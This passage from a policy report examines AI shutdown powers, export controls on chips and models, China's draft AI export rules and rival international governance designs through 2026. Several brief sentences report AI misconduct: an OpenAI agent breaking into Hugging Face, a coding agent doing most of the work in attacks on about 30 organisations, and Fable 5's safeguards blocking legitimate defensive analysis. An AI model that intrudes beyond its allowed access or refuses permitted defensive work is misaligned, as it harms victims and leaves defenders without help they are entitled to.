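The opposing view is that a law would make the power permanent and easier to use. The Next Web noted that the sitting administration would decide when to order a shutdown, and allies that distrust its motives may also distrust its findings about a model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bills differ on who would hold the power: one gives it to Homeland Security, another to Commerce and a third to the companies. The scope is also unclear, because an order against a product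 that incorporates a model could stop a whole hospital application or only the model inside it.

As written, the AI Kill Switch Act would do little to reassure allies, because it would add a new way for them to lose access to a model without preventing another improvised cutoff. Suppose a government puts the yearly chance of an improvised cutoff at 5% and the chance of a shutdown under the Act at 1%. Passing the Act would raise that government's total risk of losing access to about 6% a year. The added risk is small and may be justified, but a government that was considering a fallback model would still want one.

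The FRONTIER Act is more promising because it would replace at least some improvised orders. Allies would have more reason to trust it if Congress removed the power to single out categories of persons and barred Commerce from using export controls to do the same thing. Foreigners would then lose access to a model because of a catastrophic risk only when Americans lost access too.

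## Whether other states copy the restrictions, 2022 to 2026

UMC Utrecht could keep a Chinese model in reserve in case of another American order, but only while China lets its companies supply one. In October 2026, four months after the order on Fable and Mythos, the Chinese government proposed requiring export licences for the country's most capable models. The Netherlands, Japan and Malaysia had already adopted controls like the American ones on chips or chipmaking machines. Similar rules don't prove that one government copied another, because both may fear the same thing.

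### Four ways a policy can spread

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice changes the likelihood that others adopt the same policy. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion. It uses them to explain the spread of free markets and democracy, but they also suit export controls.

| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the policy | Evidence that would show it |
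|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger state threatens or rewards it | Pressure beforehand, and adoption by states that depend on the stronger one |
| Competition | A rival's policy puts it at a disadvantage | Adoption by direct rivals soon after the first one moves |
| Learning | It sees that the policy worked elsewhere | Officials cite results, and failures discourage adoption |
| Emulation | It wants to act as leading states do | Copied wording or numbers, even where they have little local use |

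A government might also have adopted the policy without any example to follow. The effect of the American example is the difference between two probabilities:

P(adopts | danger, US restricts) − P(adopts | danger, US does not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of countries facing some danger restrict a technology after the United States does, and 30% would have done so anyway. The US restriction then accounts for ten percentage points. Nobody can observe how many countries would have acted anyway, so the evidence has to come from things like the timing and wording of their restrictions and what their officials were offered or threatened with.

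Of the four mechanisms, retaliation is closest to competition, but the fit is imperfect. A government that retaliates wants to hurt the state that imposed restrictions first, and may drop its own rule if offered enough in return.

### Chipmaking machines and chips in transit

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but some of the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In January 2023 officials from the three countries reached an unpublished agreement in Washington. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July. On 1 September the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print circuits through a thin layer of water. Neither government named China as the target.

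Washington had a strong bargaining position because ASML's machines contain American parts, so it could have extended its own rules to cover them if the Dutch had refused. It did so in October 2023 for an older ASML machine going to certain Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of that machine the following year. In December 2024 BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan from a new rule on foreign-made equipment because they had comparable controls, so countries that cooperated kept control of their own licences.

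The Dutch had their own security concerns about China. Their intelligence services had warned about Chinese espionage, and ASML said in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. But the government had had such concerns for years without restricting these machines, and it had also been under American pressure when it stopped ASML from sending China its most advanced machines in 2019. Coercion seems the best explanation for the timing, even if the Dutch agreed more readily because they shared some of the concern.

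US pressure on allies continued in April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act, a bill to align allies' equipment controls with American ones, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen city trade bulletin. Japan tightened its equipment controls again that August.

Malaysia doesn't make frontier chips or the machines that produce them, but many American chips pass through it. In July 2025, soon after reports that Washington was considering limits on AI chip sales to Malaysia, the government began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. The US rule of November 2026 made the threat explicit. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose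 their AI processor imports and power use.

### China's controls on minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used to make chips and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The rare-earth rules that China announced on 9 October 2025 followed the American model much more closely. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if the goods were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. American rules similarly cover foreign goods based on their American content or the American technology used to make them. A covered motor worth $1,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if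 it contained $1 of Chinese rare earths. The American limit for most destinations is usually 25%, or $250 for a product of the same value, but it is zero for some chipmaking equipment.

Ten days before the announcement, BIS had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company, and the Chinese rules also had a 50% ownership test. Chinese officials are unlikely to have arrived at all these features independently.

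China also suspended the rules for a year in November 2025, three weeks before the 0.1% limit was due to start. In return, the United States held back tariffs, including an extra 100% on Chinese goods, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026). China has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and extended a separate pause on the gallium ban to 27 January. China would have been less likely to suspend its controls in exchange for lower tariffs if it had considered foreign-made magnets a serious danger.

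China therefore copied the legal technique, but its motive looks like retaliation and bargaining. It may also have learned from experience, since Beijing had seen from the American rules how much harm such controls could do, and its own controls then won a concession. China could make such a threat because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

Some of China's other responses have closely matched the measures they answered. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026) reports that in July 2026 China put 14 EU organisations on its export-control list in response to an EU decision to list 14 Chinese ones. Other responses have differed in kind. After the United States banned new foreign models of humanoid and four-legged robots, China announced that it would require export licences for some robots and their software from 29 December (UA.News'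 *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026)). This is a rival measure but not a copy of the US ban, because it restricts China's own exports.

### China's draft controls on AI models

China condemned American controls on AI models before it proposed its own. When the AI Diffusion Framework appeared in January 2025, China's Commerce Ministry called the limits on chips and model parameters a misuse of export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Six would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

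One of those requirements would cover the core technology of the most capable models, including their weights and source code. A model would need to meet only one of these tests:

- at least 10^26 operations used in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the Biden administration used the same figure of 10^26 in a 2023 executive order and again in the AI Diffusion Framework. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth as many. The parameter test, which has no American equivalent, already applied to four models, including Kimi K3. This looks like emulation, since China adopted the American figure even though only its own parameter test applies to any models yet. But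 a government looking for a power of ten just above its own largest models would have picked 10^26 anyway.

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's official explanation that every major economy already controls such exports to some degree and that China consulted international practice. Beijing has an obvious reason to say this about a policy it had recently condemned, so the statement is better evidence of how China justifies the draft than of why China wrote it.

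#### What the draft would restrict

The draft differs sharply from the June order in what it would stop a foreign customer from doing.

| How a Dutch hospital gets the model | US order of June 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's online service | Licence needed | Not covered |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Neither model had public weights | Not covered |
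| As a private copy of a restricted model on its own servers | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The ministry also promises automatic licences for new open releases, so companies could generally export them as soon as they filed the paperwork. Most of the Utrecht hospital's fallback would still be available. The hospital would have trouble only if it wanted a large unpublished model installed on its own machines, which would best protect it from an American cutoff.

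China had not adopted the draft by late November, but one part, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies, has applied since 16 October. These exports include licences for foreigners to use a model's weights. On 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes this as state approval, which suggests that registration may be more than a formality. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the limit.

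#### Did the June order cause it?

The timing is consistent with China copying the US restrictions. By July its Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared that the United States would use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software.

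However, China had been moving toward such restrictions for years. It restricted exports of speech recognition and recommendation technology in August 2020, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020), while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. In April 2026, two months before the order, China made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins that builds AI agents. The draft also concerns the transfer of weights and code, so it resembles the AI Diffusion Framework more than an order that cut off an online service.

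The danger the ministry cites is real. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski). Any government whose companies make such tools has reason to control them, whatever Washington does. A shared fear of hacking could explain why the draft would ban exports of some AI technology for writing malicious code.

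Announcement 48 also covers 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones, which fear of hacking can't explain. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times, in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), that China holds a growing edge in these industries. A commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), welcomes the list as bargaining chips to match American control of semiconductors. Competition therefore explains the draft better than emulation does, and it would probably have led to a list like this even without the June order.

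Competition can also give a government a reason not to copy a rival's restrictions. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that if China withholds its models from foreign buyers, the United States should spread its own and win those customers. He expects buyers who lose access to one supplier to turn to another.

### American proposals to limit Chinese models

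In the summer of 2026 the US government also considered keeping Chinese open-weight models out of the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies if they had stolen American technology. The White House favoured banning particular models rather than all of them, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

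*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes several legal routes to restricting Chinese AI models in the US, including limits on government purchases, a rule for critical infrastructure and the emergency powers law. The Defense Department and some other agencies had already banned Chinese models from their systems. A wider ban would have affected many American companies. Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, though companies that use OpenRouter may be unusually willing to switch models.

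Start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July, arguing that a ban would weaken them and help the largest AI companies gain a monopoly. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, as a common technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

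Many signatories had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out access to them. OpenAI signed after the letter came out, although the New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions. The best practical argument came from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agent had broken into. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, whose safeguards could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. It then contained the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

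A ban on Chinese models would have brought American policy closer to China's, because China has not approved any American models for domestic use. But there is little sign that American officials were copying China. Supporters of restrictions cited TikTok as a precedent, and the accusation of theft did not depend on whether China allowed American models.

If Washington bans Chinese models, it may press allies to do the same, as it did with Huawei's telecommunications equipment. MacCarthy expects this to be difficult after the June order, because a country that gave up Chinese models would rely even more on American ones, which it could lose overnight.

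### Shutdown powers in other countries

The American bills to create a shutdown power date from July 2026 and later, so any law passed earlier cannot have copied them.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it, or recall it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese threshold. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, ten days after the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House. The EU law also requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or something similar, which was already in the Commission's first draft in 2021.

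These powers apply to the European market. If the Commission ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, a hospital in Utrecht would lose access while one in Boston kept it. Europe's own regulator would then have caused the kind of cutoff that Europeans fear from the US. The Utrecht hospital could at least challenge the decision in its own legal system, because the Commission is answerable to European courts.

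China has regulated public AI services since August 2023. A service able to influence public opinion needs a security assessment before it opens, and regulators can suspend one that breaks the rules. Hogue-Spears (2026) notes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that 346 services had filed with the regulator by April 2025. The system mostly polices political content, but he thinks Beijing could extend it to dangerous capabilities without a new law. Nonbinding official guidance from September 2025 recommends "circuit breakers" under human control.

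South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. It lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. That power does not cover a dangerous model whose maker has obeyed the law. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to test models by agreement with developers, and the institute has no power to stop a model.

Other countries could instead have influenced the US bills, but the bills' sponsors also had a domestic precedent. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. Shutdown powers look like the clearest case of governments responding separately to the same danger, because their legal designs differ and they appeared in places with quite different relations with Washington.

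### States that did not restrict anything

Most governments that disliked the American restrictions responded without imposing similar ones. The EU proposed purchasing rules. Its cloud levels would keep some foreign companies out of public contracts but would not stop European companies from selling abroad. Canada bought a stake in Cohere and joined Europe's supercomputing programme. India moved closer to the American-led Pax Silica alliance before the June order, and France did so after it.

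Most states have little AI technology to withhold, so the fact that they haven't restricted it is weak evidence of whether they would want to. France is a better test because Mistral makes a model that other countries might miss if they lost access. Mistral kept publishing its model weights after June, and French politicians asked for more customers for European technology, not for limits on its export. South Korea also has capable model developers and has shown no sign of restricting them.

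Coercion is the best-supported explanation for why other states copied the restrictions, at least among countries that depend on the United States. The Dutch, Japanese and Malaysian controls all followed American pressure, and those governments would otherwise have had little reason to act when they did. But these controls cover chips and equipment rather than AI models. China is the only other government to have moved towards controlling exports of its own models, and competition and retaliation explain that move better than a wish to follow the American example.

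Of the possible reasons for copying the restrictions, learning from their results has the least support. A government judging the June order by its results would have seen a legally doubtful rule that cut off the country's own citizens and lasted 18 days. The Chinese ministry had four months to study the order and left online access out of its draft.

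## Rival designs for international AI governance by December 2026

In December 2026 no treaty limited when the United States or China could cut off another country's access to AI. Governments were pursuing four arrangements for deciding who gets access and who sets the rules, and some took part in several at once. The EU, for example, joined the American-led network in June, asked Washington for a guarantee of access and did not get one, then brought Canada into its own supercomputing programme in October.

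| Design | Members | Main rule | Who can cut off whom | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supply network | The United States and about 25 partners | Trade AI technology and its inputs with trusted partners | Washington can cut off any partner; a few partners could withhold machines or minerals | Running, but non-binding |
| Access assurances | The United States and chosen allies | Washington limits its own power to cut allies off | Washington, for stated reasons | One promise, to the UAE, covering chips |
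| Pooling among middle powers | The EU, Canada and possibly others | Members share machines and models | The government hosting the machines; Washington, through chips | Shared supercomputers, with larger centres short of money |
| UN bodies and US–China talks | Nearly every state, or just two | Share evidence and discuss limits | No change | Meetings, with no binding limits |

### The American supply network

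The Trump administration wants its allies to run American AI and help supply what is needed to build it. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes an exchange of American software and AI infrastructure for access to allies' chip factories, critical minerals and advanced manufacturing. The American AI Exports Program handles sales, and an alliance called Pax Silica organises the suppliers.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group led by an American company to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The program excludes companies and open-weight models from "countries of concern", which include China.

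In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. Mistral could fill that role in France but not in Poland. An open-weight Mistral model could still go into a Polish package if an American company, which has to obey American orders, deployed and supported it.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups (IT之家, *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*). The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead these groups, and that a second route for groups formed around a particular foreign deal opened on 30 November.

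The chosen groups get help with marketing, financing and licence applications. But selection does not guarantee them an export licence or guarantee their customers continued supply. On 11 June, the day before the order to Anthropic, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The order made such statecraft harder, because buyers who doubt American reliability need more from Washington than marketing.

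#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026). By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, a total of 26, probably because ITIF leaves out Taiwan. The varied membership includes Argentina, Kazakhstan and Qatar as well as Germany and Japan (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

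The statement on AI opportunity commits its signatories to "pro-innovation" regulation and to exploring joint exports of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Bean also finds few tangible results so far, among them a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project for customs and shipping in Panama.

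Members joined partly to improve their standing in Washington. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that when the UAE signed in January, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said membership gave it access to scarce technology "in a very structured way" and confirmed it as a trusted partner. India had a particular reason to welcome an American offer, since the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework had put it in the middle tier (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie describes Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to spread American AI and contain Chinese technology.

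Membership does not guarantee access. Singapore was a founding member, but the November 2026 chip rule put it among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Qatar got more from a separate agreement with Washington that month, which allows tens of billions of dollars in chip exports (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)).

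The EU signed on 23 June, while Fable and Mythos were still offline. Reiners reports that before signing, the EU received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, so it kept some control over its best source of leverage. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one.

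ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* welcomes the EU's entry into Pax Silica but argues that it conflicts somewhat with the proposed cloud law, which could keep American AI out of sensitive public services. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as contributing to technology sovereignty. Joining Pax Silica and adopting the cloud law are compatible if Europe is hedging.

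On 15 November members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* says the declaration sets up working groups to protect technology and infrastructure, under the slogan "Collaborative Sovereignty". This may help members against theft or a Chinese embargo, but the United States, which could also cut off their access, is itself a member. The Philippines expected to sign its own framework agreement by year-end, despite protests over a planned 4,000-acre industrial centre that critics say could displace farmers and fishers (*Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026)).

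### Helberg's case against "digital sovereignty"

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, gives the fullest defence of the American approach in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud, a national model and a national champion. He argues that they would all make much the same product for markets too small to support it, and that by the time they had copied the latest American breakthrough, American companies would have moved on to the next one.

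Helberg would rather countries specialise. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G network equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud software and AI. He wants other countries to do the same with AI, combining one partner's computing power with another's minerals, talent or capital. He thinks each country should own the knowledge its firms and institutions gain from using the technology.

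The economic part of this argument is strong. Most countries can't afford to build frontier models, and subsidising dozens of similar models that are a year out of date would be a poor use of public money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called complete technological self-containment unrealistic for any country (GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*), and few European officials would disagree.

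But Reiners objects that Helberg never addresses why Europe wants sovereignty, which is a serious omission. A country can accept that American AI is better and cheaper and still worry about losing it overnight. The 5G example even supports the Europeans. The United States kept Huawei out of its networks largely because it distrusted the Chinese government. In doing so, the United States judged suppliers partly by who could give them orders, as the EU's cloud bill would.

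Helberg's argument also has little bearing on a modest fallback. The ten racks of processors in the earlier worked example would only need to keep a hospital's software working during a cutoff, not produce inventions or a profit.

### American leadership with access assurances

Access assurances would keep allies on American technology and limit Washington's freedom to withdraw it. The G7 discussed one version at its summit in France in June, days after the order to Anthropic. Under that version, vetted allies and companies would have regained access to the restricted models through a "trusted partner" channel. According to Bertuzzi in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due at the leaders' working lunch, which gave allies a rare chance to press their case with him and President Trump together.

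The summit produced no lasting scheme. Two weeks later, Washington withdrew the controls that had been the immediate reason for one. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the talks.

The UAE has the closest thing to a working assurance. Under its AI partnership with the United States, the Trump administration promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, including audits and joint oversight. Chavez reports that officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in the spring. But the promise covers only chips, and the June order applied everywhere, so customers in the UAE lost access to Fable too.

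#### Chavez's rules for a cutoff

Chavez proposes a broader bargain for allies and trusted partners that accept security commitments. The United States could cut off a partner only on listed grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or suffering a serious security breach. It would normally have to state its legal authority, give notice and allow the partner to fix the problem. A full cutoff would be the last resort, and AI used in essential public services such as health care would keep running even then.

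A separate rule would apply when officials are worried about a model rather than a customer. They would have to justify the restriction's scope and choose the narrowest form that dealt with the danger. There would also be a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies.

Suppose testers find in March 2027 that a new American model can write working attacks on the software that controls water plants. UMC Utrecht uses the model to summarise patient records, a Dutch bank to look for flaws in its systems, and a Dutch water company to defend its plants.

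None of these customers has done anything wrong, so the listed grounds would not justify cutting off the Netherlands. Officials could still restrict the model under the rule on dangerous capabilities and could probably skip the notice period. If they could reliably block hacking requests, the hospital would keep its summaries and the bank would lose one tool for a while, which would be much better than what happened in June.

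The water company is the hard case because it provides an essential service, and so should keep access, but needs the capability that alarmed officials. Chavez's intermediate steps, which include slower service and a supervised handover, might help, but someone would still have to decide within hours whether the company could use the model safely. If the Commerce Department made that decision alone, the Dutch government would still depend on the same officials, though under better rules.

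Advance notice of a cutoff can also fail to protect a customer. Chavez gives the example of the Swiss bank MBaer, which the US Treasury proposed in February 2026 to cut off from the American financial system. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but the day after the proposal the bank dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence and went into liquidation. An AI company's customers might also leave within a day if they heard that its American supplier was about to withdraw, though a hospital's patients would not.

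#### Could a later president break the promise?

A president can withdraw an executive promise much more easily than Congress can repeal the laws that permit a cutoff. Chavez calls this permanent power with temporary restraint. His example is President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share safety results, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

ECFR's *Get over your X* describes a fictional scenario in which Trump gives himself power to declare a "digital security emergency" and limit foreigners' use of American cloud and AI services, citing European digital taxes as a threat. If the promise listed the permitted grounds for restrictions, such an order would be an obvious breach, but the list would not stop a president willing to break the promise.

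If the United States broke a public promise, other partners would trust it less. It has also accepted limits that lasted. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting European payment data from SWIFT, allied governments won European oversight of each request. Chavez would start with terms in individual deals under the American AI Exports Program and move them into law once they had worked. A statute would be harder to reverse than those terms, but still weaker than the commitment to build GPS satellites that cannot degrade the civilian signal.

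A promise does not have to be perfect to change what a state builds. In the invented example used earlier, full independence was worth its cost only if the yearly risk of a cutoff exceeded 2.5%. Let the risk be 5% without a promise and 1% while a promise holds, and let h be the chance that it holds. The state's overall risk is

p = h × 1% + (1 − h) × 5%

This falls below 2.5% once h is above 62.5%. A government that thought the promise had a two-in-three chance of holding would therefore not build a complete AI industry for protection alone. It should still keep a spare model as a cheap fallback, which is worth its cost at any risk above 0.5%.

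But the government would have to estimate h for the whole life of the investment. A data centre approved in 2027 would still be running under the president who takes office in January 2029.

### Pooling among middle powers

Countries that can't afford frontier AI alone could share the cost. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the general case for middle powers acting together in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Europe should cooperate with the United States, Canada and other democracies "from a position of strength". Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy for smaller states also includes pooling capacity regionally.

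The most concrete step in 2026 was the EU-Canada partnership. Reiners sees it as an attempt to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. So far it has given Canadians the right to apply for time on European supercomputers, which is useful for research but far short of a jointly owned frontier model.

A logical next step would be for the EU to open its planned gigafactories to partners and use them to train shared models, but most of the money for Europe's own plans was still unsecured in November. Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site would cost about $47 billion. Ten equal partners would each pay $4.7 billion, nearly four times India's five-year AI budget. The site would also need new chips within a few years.

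Each partner would also be tempted to let the others pay, because if every ally could use the finished model, a government could use it without contributing. The partners could exclude countries that did not pay, but they would then be threatening one another with the kind of cutoff they had joined forces to avoid.

An independent group of middle powers would also compete with the American network for money. Bean describes a proposed Pax Silica fund that would combine investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, which are among the investors such a group would most like to attract.

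A shared project also needs rules about who can stop it. The JUPITER supercomputer is in Germany, so the German government could interrupt Canadian users' access if it had the legal power and wanted to. The members could spread the machines across several countries and give each government a copy of every finished model's weights. A member that fell out with the others would lose future versions but keep the models it already had. Neither measure would protect the group from an embargo on Nvidia chips.

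Pooling resources therefore looks more promising for running and testing models than for competing with the leading American companies. Even a modest shared alternative could strengthen its members' position in negotiations with Washington, because a supplier quickly loses leverage once its customers can buy elsewhere.

### The United Nations and the US–China talks

The United Nations is the broadest forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with yearly meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Neither can order a company to shut down a model or a government to restore access to one. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

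The UN's leadership also wants more countries to have their own AI. The Secretary-General says every country needs an "irreducible minimum" of computing power, data and models, and a proposed multibillion-dollar fund would help pay for it. Helberg criticizes both ideas. His worry about wasteful duplication is reasonable if the fund pays for dozens of national models, but weaker if it pays for machines that run existing ones. For a poor country, a shared fund might be the only realistic way to get a fallback in case it loses access to foreign AI.

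Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and presented it as a way to share AI more widely with developing countries. China's draft export controls of October 2026 weaken this offer, because members might have a voice in discussions but still need China's permission for a private copy of an unpublished model.

#### Washington and Beijing

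The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the Americans focused on misuse of AI and the Chinese on American restrictions. Official talks then largely stopped until the spring of 2026, when Mythos's hacking ability seems to have revived American interest.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that neither side put this in a written statement after the talks.

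An incident channel could be valuable even without trust, because the US and Chinese governments would both want to know quickly whether an AI-run attack was deliberate. Binding limits will be harder to agree on. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese experts fear inspections of model weights and training data would be used to spy on Chinese companies, but promises would be hard to verify without inspections. Chinese observers also doubt that American commitments would survive a change of government, and US allies have the same doubt about American assurances of access.

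Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to be cautious about a private arrangement with Washington, which could undermine its claim to represent developing countries.

A US-China agreement might also leave other countries with less access. Geopolitechs explains that Washington would want China to adopt comparable controls because, if only one of them restricts a dangerous model, criminals and terrorists can get the equivalent from the other. A Dutch bank that has lost its American supplier can also turn to China for an equivalent model. If both governments restricted the same capabilities, the bank would lose that fallback too, and the Netherlands would have had no part in the negotiations.

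### What more developers would do to safety agreements

The main safety argument against dispersing AI capacity is that more developers means more parties who can break an agreement. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) warns that national efforts built around sovereignty may undermine collective governance and make measures against AI risks less effective. If each of n developers has an independent chance c of keeping to a limit in a given year, the chance that all of them do is

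cⁿ

If each developer has a 95% chance of complying in a given year (c = 95%), two developers would both comply in about 90% of years, and ten would all comply in about 60%. These figures assume that developers act independently, but real developers do not. The true figures could be lower, because a company that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat itself.

Governments must also get private companies to comply. Weymouth (2025) observes in *Digital Disintegration* that the international order was designed to discipline states and is poorly equipped to manage technology firms' power. An agreement among ten governments would therefore depend on ten sets of domestic laws, some of them weak.

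However, most sovereign AI projects would not add a party to this calculation. A country is not developing frontier models when it runs Kimi on its own servers or trains a translation model for its civil service. An agreement to limit the most dangerous new models would mainly have to bind the companies able to build them, nearly all of which are in the United States and China. It would also have to bind developers elsewhere if a well-funded group of middle powers reached the frontier, or if training became cheap enough for many countries to catch up.

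A hospital that keeps open weights on its own machines is protected from an unfair cutoff, but its copy would also survive a justified shutdown. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw two years after a model's release, the US or Chinese government could tell the developer to stop serving it. Dozens of governments would still have to find and replace the copies in their own countries, probably with help from hospitals but with none from criminal groups.

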